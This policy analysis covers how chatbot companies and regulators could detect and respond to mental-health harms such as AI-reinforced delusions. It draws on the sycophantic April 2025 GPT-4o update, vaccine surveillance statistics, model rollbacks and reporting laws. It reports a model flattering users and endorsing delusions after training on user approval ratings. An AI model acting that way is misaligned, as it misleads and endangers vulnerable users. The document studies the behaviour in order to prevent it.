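A company that waits for proof may leave a harmful model in use for months, so it has to decide in advance what counts as an alarm and who will respond. OpenAI had not done this for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

Just after the withdrawal, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), goes through the tests.

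The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal, a score the model is trained to raise, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality) generally looked good, but none of those used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing them with the rest. These users seemed to like the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, based on interviews with employees, that they were also more likely to come back every day. Expert testers also talked to the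 model, and some said it felt slightly off.

It isn't clear how specific that last warning was. OpenAI says hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the A/B test liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

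The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once about absurd flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, to reduce the problem quickly, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

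The previous version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged this fault in the last couple of updates. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Allan Brooks began his conversation about pi in May, after the rollback.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, an optional early trial for volunteers, and announcements of small updates with their known limitations. It has kept at least some of these promises. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. Its *Model release notes* now cover minor changes of style, but a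 description such as "improves response style and quality" would not help anyone investigating a delusion.

### What could have caught it sooner

The A/B test could have caught the flattery if OpenAI had measured it. If 10% of the old version's replies were flattering and 15% of the new one's, the formula used earlier for trials shows that about 680 replies from each version, each to a different user, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Delusional episodes are too rare for the test to have detected an increase. If the example service gave its new model to 100,000 ordinary users for two weeks, it would expect 0.6 episodes, compared with 0.3 with the old model.

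The earliest warning came from voluntary reports in March, when Altman and other leaders received a surge of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. No one could tell from these emails how common such experiences were or what caused them, but the emails were a good reason to search the conversation records for similar cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

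Such a search would have been more useful for the March version than for the April one. The April update was fully in use for only about three days, too short for most delusions to develop, let alone for a clinic to record them. The March version was in use for weeks. It was also less noticeable, and public complaints did not lead OpenAI to remove it. The people who complained in April had noticed the flattery, but someone in a delusional spiral would probably have believed it.

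The company's best chance of preventing the April release was therefore to test for sycophancy beforehand and have a rule that let its expert testers block the release. To catch a fault that developed over several versions, it needed to log unusual messages from users and follow them up in its records.

### Why weekly checks need a higher bar

The example service expects 12 voluntary reports of delusional episodes every three months under the old model. Chance alone produces 20 or more about 2% of the time, so 20 is a reasonable level for an alarm. If the new model raises the expected number to 24, the count will reach 20 about 82% of the time.

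However, the company must wait three months for an answer. It could test every week instead, but repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm, as testing many subgroups does. With a 5% risk each week, the risk of at least one false alarm is 49% over 13 weeks and 93% over a year. Testing the running total instead of each week's new reports raises the risk less, because successive totals overlap, but the overall risk still exceeds 5%.

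American vaccine researchers met this problem when they began checking health records weekly. Their first test required them to choose in advance how large an increase to look for. They got opposite answers about one vaccine depending on whether they looked for a 20% increase or a doubling (Davis 2013, *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*). The statistician Martin Kulldorff therefore developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT, which estimates the size of the increase from the data. Researchers still use it, for example to check COVID-19 vaccines monthly (*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*).

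Each week, the analyst compares the total number of reports so far (c) with the number expected by then (μ). If c is larger than μ, the test score is:

LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c ÷ μ)

LLR stands for log-likelihood ratio. It measures how much better the reports fit an increased rate than the normal one. An alarm sounds when the score reaches a critical value, which the analyst fixes beforehand so that the risk of any false alarm over the whole period is 5%. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give a critical value of 3.125 for a period with 12 expected events and a rule that no alarm can sound before the third. For the example service, this gives the following boundary:

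| Invented figures | Reports expected so far | Reports that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Week 4 | 3.7 | 10 |
| Week 8 | 7.4 | 16 |
| Week 13 | 12 | 22 |

Requiring at least three reports prevents one very early report from setting off the alarm. Kulldorff and Silva find that three to six events is a reasonable minimum, because the test can then use a lower critical value for the rest of the period.

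Checking weekly raises the final alarm threshold from 20 reports to 22, but the company usually learns of a real problem much sooner. In a slightly smaller case, with ten expected events, the test detects a doubling 73% of the time. When it does, the alarm comes after an average of 4.1 expected events, which the example service would reach in about four and a half weeks. That is still too slow for a fault like April's. Even if a new model doubled the number of reports from its first day, the chance of reaching five reports in the first week would be 4%.

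A maxSPRT watch has a fixed end, so it suits the months after a release. For a model that has been in use for a long time, a cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is often more practical. The analyst keeps a running score:

new score = old score + this week's reports − 1.33, or 0 if the result is negative

The 1.33 lies between the 0.92 reports a week the company normally expects and the 1.85 it would expect after a doubling. In normal weeks the score tends to fall back to zero, so a quiet year does not delay detection of a later rise. Five weeks with 2, 3, 1, 3 and 3 reports would give scores of 0.67, 2.34, 2.01, 3.68 and 5.35, so an alarm set to sound at any score above 5 would sound in the fifth week. With that threshold, the chart would take nine or ten weeks on average to detect a doubling and would give a false alarm roughly once in five years.

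### When the expected number is wrong

These methods correct for chance, but not for a wrong expected number. If the example service gains 20% more users, it should expect 14.4 reports, and if nobody updates the expected number, the risk of a false alarm at 20 reports rises from 2% to about 9%. The vaccine researchers made a similar mistake in an early trial of their system, when an older whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, contrary to earlier studies. Davis explains that recorded seizures had been rising, probably because the health plans were collecting better data, and that the expected result appeared once the analysts adjusted for the trend.

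*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that a duplicate or hoax report may set off an alarm before anyone removes it, whereas analysts can safely add a genuine case they missed at an earlier check. Staff should therefore look for duplicates before each weekly test.

A large company will watch many combinations of harm and model. If it watches 50, expects 12 reports a quarter for each, and sets the quarterly alarm at 20, it should expect about one false alarm a quarter. If reports truly double for one combination in 100, only about 28% of alarms will reflect a real doubling. Raising the threshold to 22 would cut false alarms to just over one a year, but the chance of catching a doubling would fall from 82% to 69%. For serious harm the lower threshold is probably better, provided that an alarm leads to an investigation rather than automatic withdrawal of the model.

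### From an alarm to a decision

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out how drug companies and regulators handle signals. A chatbot company could adapt it into four steps:

1. **Check the data, within one working day.** Staff remove duplicates and ask whether the reporting form, the number of users, the classifier or the news coverage has changed. They check which model each person was using when symptoms began.
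2. **Compare the streams, within three working days.** They look for the same rise in conversation records, clinics and tests of the model's behaviour.
3. **Grade the signal, at the same time.** They record how severe the harm is, whether people recover, how many users have the model, whether children or people with earlier illness are among those affected, and whether other models probably share the fault.
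4. **Decide, by the end of the third day.** One named person chooses interim measures and sets a date, no more than 30 days away, for a full assessment.

The limits of three working days and 30 days resemble European deadlines for urgent drug safety problems and for confirming signals, respectively. The European guideline also allows protective measures before the formal assessment ends.

Agreement between data streams is convincing only if the same error could not have affected them all. News coverage, for example, could raise both voluntary reports and clinic counts even if harm had not increased. The agreement would be harder to dismiss if an unchanged classifier also showed a simultaneous rise in long conversations where the AI endorses delusions.

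Disagreement between monitoring systems can also be informative. In 2005, soon after the meningitis vaccine Menactra was introduced, the US voluntary reporting system received a few reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. The weekly checks of health records found no increase. Davis says that this was reassuring but did not prove the vaccine safe, because the number of vaccinated people was still small, but it helped officials continue vaccination while they gathered more data.

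A safety lead with clinical advice should decide when to act, not someone whose targets depend on daily use. A head of product could appeal to the chief executive in writing, but the interim measures would stay in force during the appeal. This independence matters because the pressure to increase use continues after a scandal. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

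The company should also record every decision and the reasons for it, including decisions to do nothing. If a second alarm sounds six months later, the staff on duty will need to know why their predecessors dismissed the first.

### Matching the response to the evidence

| Action | Evidence that would justify it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | One credible report of serious harm, or any alarm | It protects nobody in the meantime |
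| Offer human help | Signs of danger in one person's conversation | Many flags are false, and contact may feel like surveillance |
| Warn users and clinicians | A signal that survives the data checks | It prompts more reports, so later counts are harder to compare |
| Adjust the model | Tests in which it reinforces delusions | The adjusted model may have new faults |
| Limit long sessions | Episodes concentrated among people with very long sessions | It interrupts harmless work and may cut off someone in crisis |
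| Roll back | Two independent streams that agree, or a severe fault in tests, and a safer version to restore | Users lose improvements and a model they may rely on |

The company doesn't have to take these in order. Someone who describes a suicide plan needs help whether or not the model caused the distress. OpenAI offers crisis hotlines in such conversations and suggests breaks during long sessions. In February 2026, it announced plans to let adults name a trusted contact to receive a notification. This could be especially useful for users with delusions, because relatives often notice the illness before the user does. But the user has to choose the contact while well, and someone who lives alone and relies on a chatbot for company may have nobody to name.

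Adjusting a model can be quick. OpenAI, for example, rewrote the system prompt within two days of the full release. Retraining takes longer but can achieve more. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesirable ones from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This was a large improvement, but many undesirable replies remained.

Vaccine officials have sometimes changed how a vaccine is used instead of withdrawing it. Weekly monitoring showed that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox doubled the risk of seizures compared with giving the chickenpox vaccine separately. Officials recommended separate injections for the first dose in young children, unless parents preferred the combined vaccine. If harmful episodes occurred mainly among chatbot users who used memory across conversations, the company could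 turn off memory for new users without changing the rest of the product.

A rollback is useful only if the older version is safer, so the company should keep at least one earlier version that has passed long-conversation tests and rerun those tests before restoring it. It should also keep the faulty version for investigators. The latest fixed copy of GPT-4o available to outside developers dates from November 2024 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*), so researchers outside OpenAI cannot rerun their tests on fixed copies of the versions that people used in the spring of 2025.

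### What a withdrawal costs heavy users

Some heavy users benefit from a chatbot, and many of those who don't will still be upset to lose it. In February 2023 the companion app Replika, under pressure from Italy's data protection authority, stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic role play. The chatbots asked to change the subject instead. Users described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March the company let existing users restore their old companions.

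*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found more signs of mourning and poor mental health in forum posts after the update than before it. Active users surveyed for the paper felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. In a related survey, described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet.

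OpenAI had a milder version of this experience in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Within days it restored the old model for some users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest on X. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. Many people objected mainly to having no choice. OpenAI retired the model in February 2026 with two weeks' notice. According to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose it each day by then.

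On a service with 800 million users, 0.1% would be 800,000 people, so the percentage is a poor guide to the consequences, just as averages are a poor guide to harm.

The protests are a poor guide too, because Lai's posts came from just 381 accounts and people who felt indifferent or relieved had little reason to write. Comparing forum posts before and after a change can also mislead, because distressed people may post more while contented ones stop posting. These studies are good evidence that a withdrawal can cause real grief, but none of the findings above measures how many people became seriously ill or how long the grief lasted.

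A user's plea to keep a model doesn't show that the model was good for them. Sharma and colleagues found that people may like conversations with Claude that could disempower them. A user whose delusion depends on a chatbot will also defend the chatbot fiercely. But treating attachment as a symptom would be just as wrong, since someone may miss GPT-4o because it helped them write.

The harm a rollback causes can be roughly weighed against the harm it prevents. Suppose that losing the new model distresses 5,000 of the example service's 100,000 heavy users, and that 50 of them have a crisis as serious as a delusional episode. Rolling back would still prevent 200 episodes in the first three months and another 200 in every later quarter, while the distress would mostly occur once. Rolling back would be harder to justify for a model that people had used for two years, which is a reason to act early,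 before they become attached.

How a company withdraws a model also matters. De Freitas and colleagues propose letting people restore a companion's earlier identity to reduce their sense of loss. That makes sense after a change of style, but after a safety withdrawal it would return the risky model to the people most drawn to it. A company could instead give notice when the danger allows, explain the reason, let people keep their conversations, and try to preserve the old model's warmth without its readiness to agree. It should avoid silently switching models mid-conversation, because a frightened or paranoid user could easily find the change sinister. Wu describes how OpenAI's use of such switches in sensitive conversations became part of the dispute over GPT-4o.

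### Acting before the cause is certain

In July 1999, the CDC, the US public health agency, recommended suspending RotaShield, a new vaccine against a stomach virus, before its own studies were complete. There had been 15 reports, 14 of them unsolicited, of intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into another. The agency recorded that eight of the 15 infants needed surgery and that all recovered. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October, after more than 500,000 infants had received it. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* gives the eventual estimate of one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants, which implies 50 to 100 extra cases in total.

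Waiting can do far more harm. The painkiller Vioxx stayed on sale until 2004, but Davis notes that some researchers argue its risk to the heart was visible up to four years earlier.

A calculation can show when early action is justified. Suppose the example company thinks that a rollback would do as much harm, through distress and lost usefulness, as 40 serious episodes. Waiting three months for better evidence would allow 200 additional episodes if the new model is responsible and none if it isn't. Rolling back now is better on average if the chance that the model is responsible exceeds 40 ÷ 200, or 20%. A warning might prevent only 20 episodes but do as much harm as two, so a 10% chance would be enough to justify one. These weights are guesses, but a decision to wait also relies on guesses about them, which companies usually don't write down.

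There are two serious objections to acting on early reports. First, repeated false alarms would harm users who rely on a stable product and teach people to ignore warnings. If officials had stopped using Menactra after the first few reports, adolescents would have lost protection against meningitis because of a suspicion that the health records did not support. Second, a hasty fix may be dangerous, since a model that rejects every odd idea might drive a suspicious user to a worse chatbot. These are weak reasons for doing nothing, because a company can restore a model it withdrew by mistake but can't undo a suicide. But they are good reasons to start with reversible measures and set a date for reviewing them.

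### A small companion app and a large company

A companion app with 50,000 weekly users and the example service's overall risk under the old model would have about one serious episode every three months. If people reported 6% of episodes, the app would receive about one report every four years. Kulldorff and Silva calculate that with one expected event, a sequential test has a 23% chance of detecting a doubling of risk and a 99% chance of detecting a tenfold rise. The app would take about four years to reach one expected report. With 20 expected events, which the example service would accumulate in five months, the chance of detecting a doubling is 94%.

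The small app's operator should therefore treat every credible report of serious harm as a signal and read the whole account, rather than rely on statistical alarms. The European Medicines Agency likewise lets drug companies review individual cases, use statistics or do both, depending on the size of the data set.

| Task | Small companion app | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | A link in the app and a public page; a named person reads every report within a day | A trained team in several languages, with urgent reports read within hours |
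| Conversation records | Human review of reported cases, with consent | Weekly stratified samples and checked classifiers |
| Alarms | Any credible serious case | Sequential tests for each major harm and model |
| Tests before release | A standard set of long simulated conversations | The same, plus expert testers who can block a release and a staggered rollout |
| Clinical evidence | A psychiatrist on call | Funding for independent sentinel clinics |
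| Response | An earlier version ready to restore within a day | The same, plus a safety lead on duty at all hours |

Small companies should pool their reports, with personal details removed, because 200 such apps together would have as many users as the example service. They also need to know when a supplier changes the model behind their product. Replika once ran on OpenAI's technology, and an app like that could become more dangerous without its own staff changing anything. A contract could require the supplier to announce each change, so that the app's staff can repeat their tests before the change reaches users.

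How much monitoring an app needs depends on how people use it as well as how many users it has. Companion apps invite long, intimate conversations, which are rarer on general chatbots. If all 50,000 of the app's users had the same risk as the example service's heavy users, the app would have about 50 episodes every three months, a quarter as many as a service 200 times its size. An app like that needs more than the minimum programme, even if it has only a dozen employees.

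## Reporting duties and outside access to company data

Few laws require a chatbot company to do this monitoring or report what it finds. To see what the existing laws cover, suppose a 42-year-old accountant with no psychiatric diagnosis talks to the example service for several months. She comes to believe that it has shown her a secret code in the world's bank transfers, stops sleeping, and spends two weeks in hospital. She never mentions suicide or self-harm. Her husband reports the episode to the company.

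The table gives the main reporting duties as of December 2026.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline and recipient | Start | Does it cover her case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Every year, whatever happens: number of crisis referrals, and suicide protocols | Annual, to the state Office of Suicide Prevention | 1 July 2027 | No |
| Oregon SB 1546 | The same | 31 December each year, on a public website | 1 January 2027 | No |
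| Washington HB 2225 | The same | Last calendar year's count, on the company's website | 1 January 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health and some other serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 for a death, to a national authority or the EU's AI Office | December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay", to the AI Office; the code of practice sets 15 days for harm to health and 10 for a death | August 2025 | Possibly |
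| US medical-device rules | Death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed, to the FDA | In force | No |
| British medical-device rules | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health, 2 for a serious public health threat, to the MHRA | June 2025 | No |

### American state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity are exempt. The example service probably fits the definition, because people use it for much more than work. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, took the law to cover ChatGPT. But JCOTS's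 *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, mentions analyses warning that the exemptions in such laws may exclude mainstream chatbots.

Even if SB 243 covers the service, it does little to help the accountant. The company must report how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and its procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The report may include "only" this information, so a company that wanted to add its number of users, its model versions or a count of delusional episodes would have to publish them elsewhere. The accountant would also struggle to sue, because the law compensates people only for injuries that result from a breach, and failing to notice a delusion doesn't breach the law.

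The July 2025 version of the bill would have required companies to report how often users or chatbots brought up suicidal thoughts and to submit to regular outside audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law has neither requirement.

A count of referrals is a poor measure of risk. If 0.15% of the example service's users receive one referral each week, the company will make about 195,000 referrals in three months. If one in ten of the new model's 200 extra delusional episodes also led to a referral, the total would rise by 20, or 0.01%. A better detector of suicidal messages could add thousands of referrals while making users safer.

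Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026) has a narrower definition, covering only systems that remember earlier conversations, sustain a personal dialogue and ask unprompted questions about emotional topics. A general-purpose chatbot may rarely ask such questions. Reporting will also be slow, since a referral made in January 2027 goes in the report for that calendar year, which the company can publish as late as December 2028. Washington requires companies to look for signs of eating disorders as well as suicide and self-harm, but they too publish only a count of referrals and their procedures (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

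By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws that year, according to JCOTS. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares the 12 it had counted by June. All 12 require a response to suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and a few add eating disorders or violence towards others, but none of the additions it lists covers delusions. Some bills define harm in terms that would exclude the accountant even if she were a child. One bill from the Illinois General Assembly, for example, defines a "child safety incident" as death or bodily injury.

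California's second chatbot law, SB 1119, comes closer to a real monitoring system, but for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The bill changed during the summer, and the details here come from the analysis of the June version in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). That version required companies to assess risks to children, undergo annual independent audits and let third parties report incidents directly to them. The state attorney general would set up a public reporting channel and give approved researchers access to anonymised, aggregated audit data. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) does not list SB 243's reporting section among those the bill amends, so the requirement to report an annual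 count of referrals apparently remains unchanged.

Lawmakers could extend much of this to adults, but they should not copy its definition of psychological harm. The June version covered severe harm that was reasonably foreseeable for "a reasonable child". A test based on a reasonable adult would in effect be based on the average user, and tail harm falls on people who differ from that user.

SB 796, a Virginia bill that has not become law, best fits the accountant's case. According to JCOTS, it would require companies to tell the state attorney general within 15 days about any known death, suicide attempt, severe injury or psychiatric emergency linked to a chatbot. The bill covers general-purpose chatbots and people of all ages, but it applies only to companies with at least 500,000 monthly users. It would therefore exempt the small companion app described earlier, even if all the app's users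 were at high risk.

Congress has not passed a chatbot law. A pending bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would require a four-year study of chatbots and children's mental health, but would also stop states from legislating on the same matters.

### The EU AI Act

The Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. The high-risk rules, in Article 73, cover systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot does not become high-risk just because a user confides in it.

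The high-risk rules have also been delayed. The European Commission published draft guidance on them in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. An amending law then postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the Commission's AI Office will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and will receive serious-incident reports about them. The AI Office would then hold any such reports in one place, but its supervision doesn't make ChatGPT high-risk.

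The accountant's case is more likely to be covered by Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those trained with the most computing power. Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets the deadlines in the table. It counts serious harm to mental health as a serious incident, so two weeks in hospital with psychosis could well qualify.

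But a company could argue that the code is about much larger-scale dangers, since the risks it names are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company must also see at least a reasonable likelihood that its model led to the harm, and a single case can rarely establish much more than a possibility.

This condition perversely puts a heavier reporting duty on companies that compare their models. If the example company had released its new model to a random half of heavy users, it would know that the model caused about two in three of the episodes in that half, so it could hardly deny a reasonable likelihood that the model caused any given one. A company that had never compared its models could treat every episode as an ordinary first psychosis and report none. A chatbot law could avoid this problem by treating every reported psychiatric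 admission during heavy use as a suspected reaction, as drug safety rules do with spontaneous reports.

### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

Medical-device law has the kind of reporting trigger the accountant needs. In the United States, a manufacturer must report a serious injury if its device "may have" contributed to it. But a product is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. A company that sells a general assistant and makes no medical claims will usually fall outside the rules, even if millions of people use the product as a therapist.

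A small company that offers a chatbot to treat depression may therefore have to report a single hospital admission, while a general-purpose service with 1,000 times as many users has no such duty. The rule sensibly keeps kitchen knives from being regulated as surgical instruments, but it works badly for a product whose maker can see in its own records that people use it for mental health support.

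The FDA can look beyond a product's small print and use advertising and other company statements as evidence of its intended use. In June 2026, according to JCOTS, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI, claiming that its promotion of ChatGPT leads consumers to believe the chatbot has clinical expertise. That is a consumer-protection case, but similar evidence could support an argument that a chatbot is a medical device.

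In a *Science & Tech Spotlight* dated 20 November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported that the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbot for mental health care. Two companies advertise that their products have a designation for faster review, but this does not guarantee approval. The GAO lists potential harm, unproven effectiveness and changing regulation as challenges, and reports experts' warnings that some safeguards may not work. It also notes that no universal switch turns off sycophancy. Users have to change their settings or prompts, and companies have to adjust system prompts, reward signals and other parts of the system. For monitoring, each company adjustment may amount to a new version of the product.

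In Britain, the accountant's husband could send a Yellow Card report to the MHRA, although the regulator's research found that people rarely think of doing so for an app. If the chatbot isn't a medical device, the device rules wouldn't require the company to investigate.

Classifying every chatbot as a medical device would also not guarantee good monitoring. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. A narrower law requiring chatbot companies to report serious psychiatric events would be quicker to apply, and would not imply that a regulator had approved the chatbot as a treatment.

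### Why outsiders need company data

Even perfect incident reports would leave researchers without denominators, model versions and levels of exposure. Suppose that clinics find 40 heavy users with new delusions during a gradual release, and that 20 had the old model and 20 the new one. The comparison depends entirely on how many heavy users had each model:

| Invented figures: share of heavy users on the new model | Risk with the new model compared with the old |
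|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 times as high |
| 50% | the same |
| 70% | 0.4 times as high |

Only the company knows which row is right, so the clinics could spend years improving their diagnoses and still be unable to tell whether the new model is more dangerous.

Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, notes that much of what is known about how people interact with chatbots comes from short studies or company disclosures. She suggests that Congress could fund long-term research. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* observes that models change so quickly that safety findings soon become outdated. Long-term studies would therefore need dated records of model versions.

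### Three ways to give access

The cheapest method is for companies to **publish tables by level of use**. Every three months, a company could report the number of users, their hours of use and the estimated number of serious episodes, separately for each model version and for the top 1% of users, the next 9% and everyone else. It would also need to publish its definition of a serious episode and its classifier's error rates. Anyone could use the results, and a sudden rise in episodes among heavy users would be hard to hide in an overall average.

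Companies often withhold small counts to protect privacy, so dividing heavy users into many groups can make it impossible to compare models. If the example company divided its heavy users' episodes equally among 20 countries and withheld counts below ten, it would publish the new model's 15 episodes per country but not the old model's five. It is better to publish one worldwide figure for heavy users than a country breakdown with the old model's counts missing.

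The main weakness of published tables is that outsiders must trust the company's counts. A company could change its definition of an episode between releases or leave out people who closed their accounts.

In an **audited query**, an outside investigator writes the question and the company runs it on its own records. The FDA's Sentinel System works similarly with health records. An investigator might ask for the number of episodes among people who were heavy users before a release, broken down by the model they received. The company would return only totals, and an auditor would check the code and a sample of the classifications.

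A series of harmless questions can expose a person. If someone asks how many users in a town show signs of psychosis, then repeats the question without the 42-year-olds, the difference may be the accountant. One defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer so that the presence of any one person makes very little difference to it. For a simple count, a common version adds noise with this spread:

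standard deviation = √2 ÷ ε

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14. A worldwide increase from 100 to 300 episodes would still be obvious, but an increase from 5 to 15 in a single country would be indistinguishable from the noise. Each further question also weakens the protection, so the auditor has to limit the number of questions.

**Secure research access** lets approved researchers work with individual records, with names removed, on a system that prevents them from copying data. Staff check the results before release. Of the three methods, only this one would let outsiders reclassify conversations themselves, follow a user's belief as it develops or, with consent, link chatbot use to hospital records. It is also the slowest, the most expensive and the riskiest for privacy, since conversations can identify people even without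 names.

The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but it covers a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated the service. The June version of SB 1119 would give researchers much less. They could see from aggregated audit data what an auditor had counted, but they couldn't check whether the auditor had missed users' delusions.

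Large companies could publish tables routinely, regulators could use audited queries after an alarm, and a few research groups could use secure access for questions they cannot answer from totals.

### Proposals for an independent monitoring body

Someone has to receive the reports, ask the questions and decide what the answers mean. Williams and Scurrell argue that developers cannot do this reliably themselves, because they profit from releasing products, their testers tend to be technically skilled adults, and tests before release miss harm that builds up over months. Both have belonged to OpenAI's network of outside testers.

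One proposed outside system has three layers. Simulated users would continuously test chatbots for rare failures. Clinicians, psychologists and security experts would investigate the results. The third layer would monitor real use, as pharmacovigilance does for drugs, and compare each age group with its own baseline. Severity would matter more than the number of incidents, so one very serious case could trigger action. The findings would go to the company, the relevant regulators and national cybersecurity agencies.

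The case for independence is strong, and the warning about combined baselines is right. But dividing people by age would be a poor way to find the accountant. The framework lists five characteristics that affect how an AI system harms people, including the ability to disengage from rewarding interactions. Williams and Scurrell treat that ability as a particular concern for teenagers and people over 65. For people aged 26 to 64, their main concern is the authority to act on a chatbot's mistakes at work, and the tests they propose include measuring how often people challenge a wrong answer. A woman who talks to a chatbot until dawn could pass unnoticed in a group of mostly moderate users. The simple remedy is to divide each age group by level of use as well. Williams and Scurrell already suggest measuring session length and how often people return.

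The paper's evidence is also stronger on the problem than on the solution. Aviation, medicine and financial auditing show that outside oversight of safety or accounts is feasible. But nobody has tested whether the three layers together would find more chatbot harm than a company's own programme, and the paper calls for that research.

JCOTS suggests starting with existing institutions. Chatbot companies would report incidents and users' complaints to Virginia's mental health and public health departments, and local mental health services would begin recording crises associated with digital products. This would connect company reports with clinical evidence, a step the Watchtower proposal does not explicitly include. The commission acknowledges that Virginia has no oversight agency with the technical expertise for this, so it would probably have to share one with other states.

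### Objections to outside monitoring

The most practical objection is cost. The American Innovators Network, for instance, argued that SB 1119 would cost startups disproportionately. A per-user fee would avoid much of this problem. If a monitoring body cost $50 million a year and covered services with 500 million users (both figures are invented), the fee would be 10 cents per user a year. A small app would pay very little but would still have to report serious cases.

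Privacy is a good reason to limit what the body receives, but most of its work requires only totals. It could request individual conversations only with consent or within a secure research system. Users would have reason to object if it kept a second permanent copy of everyone's chats.

Liability is a harder problem because companies may worry that incident reports will help future plaintiffs. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits in November 2025, and lawyers for a company in that position might advise it not to investigate at all. American medical device law partly addresses this by stating that a report is not necessarily an admission that the product caused the injury. A chatbot law could go further and prevent plaintiffs from using the report itself as proof of fault, while leaving the conversations and internal messages available to the courts. Complete immunity would go too far,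 because it would let a company avoid responsibility for a known danger by reporting it and would deprive injured users of one of the few ways they have to obtain evidence.

The law should also punish companies for failing to look for harm, or they will be legally safer not knowing about it. For example, it could require every large company to run the same basic checks for harm among heavy users after each major release, so that no company would face extra legal risk for being unusually careful.

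Reporting duties can also overlap. TechNet, an industry group, complained with some merit that SB 1119 overlapped with SB 243. The accountant's episode could eventually require separate reports to the AI Office, a state attorney general and a health department, each with different definitions. This would waste staff time and could make one case look like three. A monitoring body would add a fourth report unless the others agreed to accept its form. With one form and one case number, the company could report once and every authority could see the same record.

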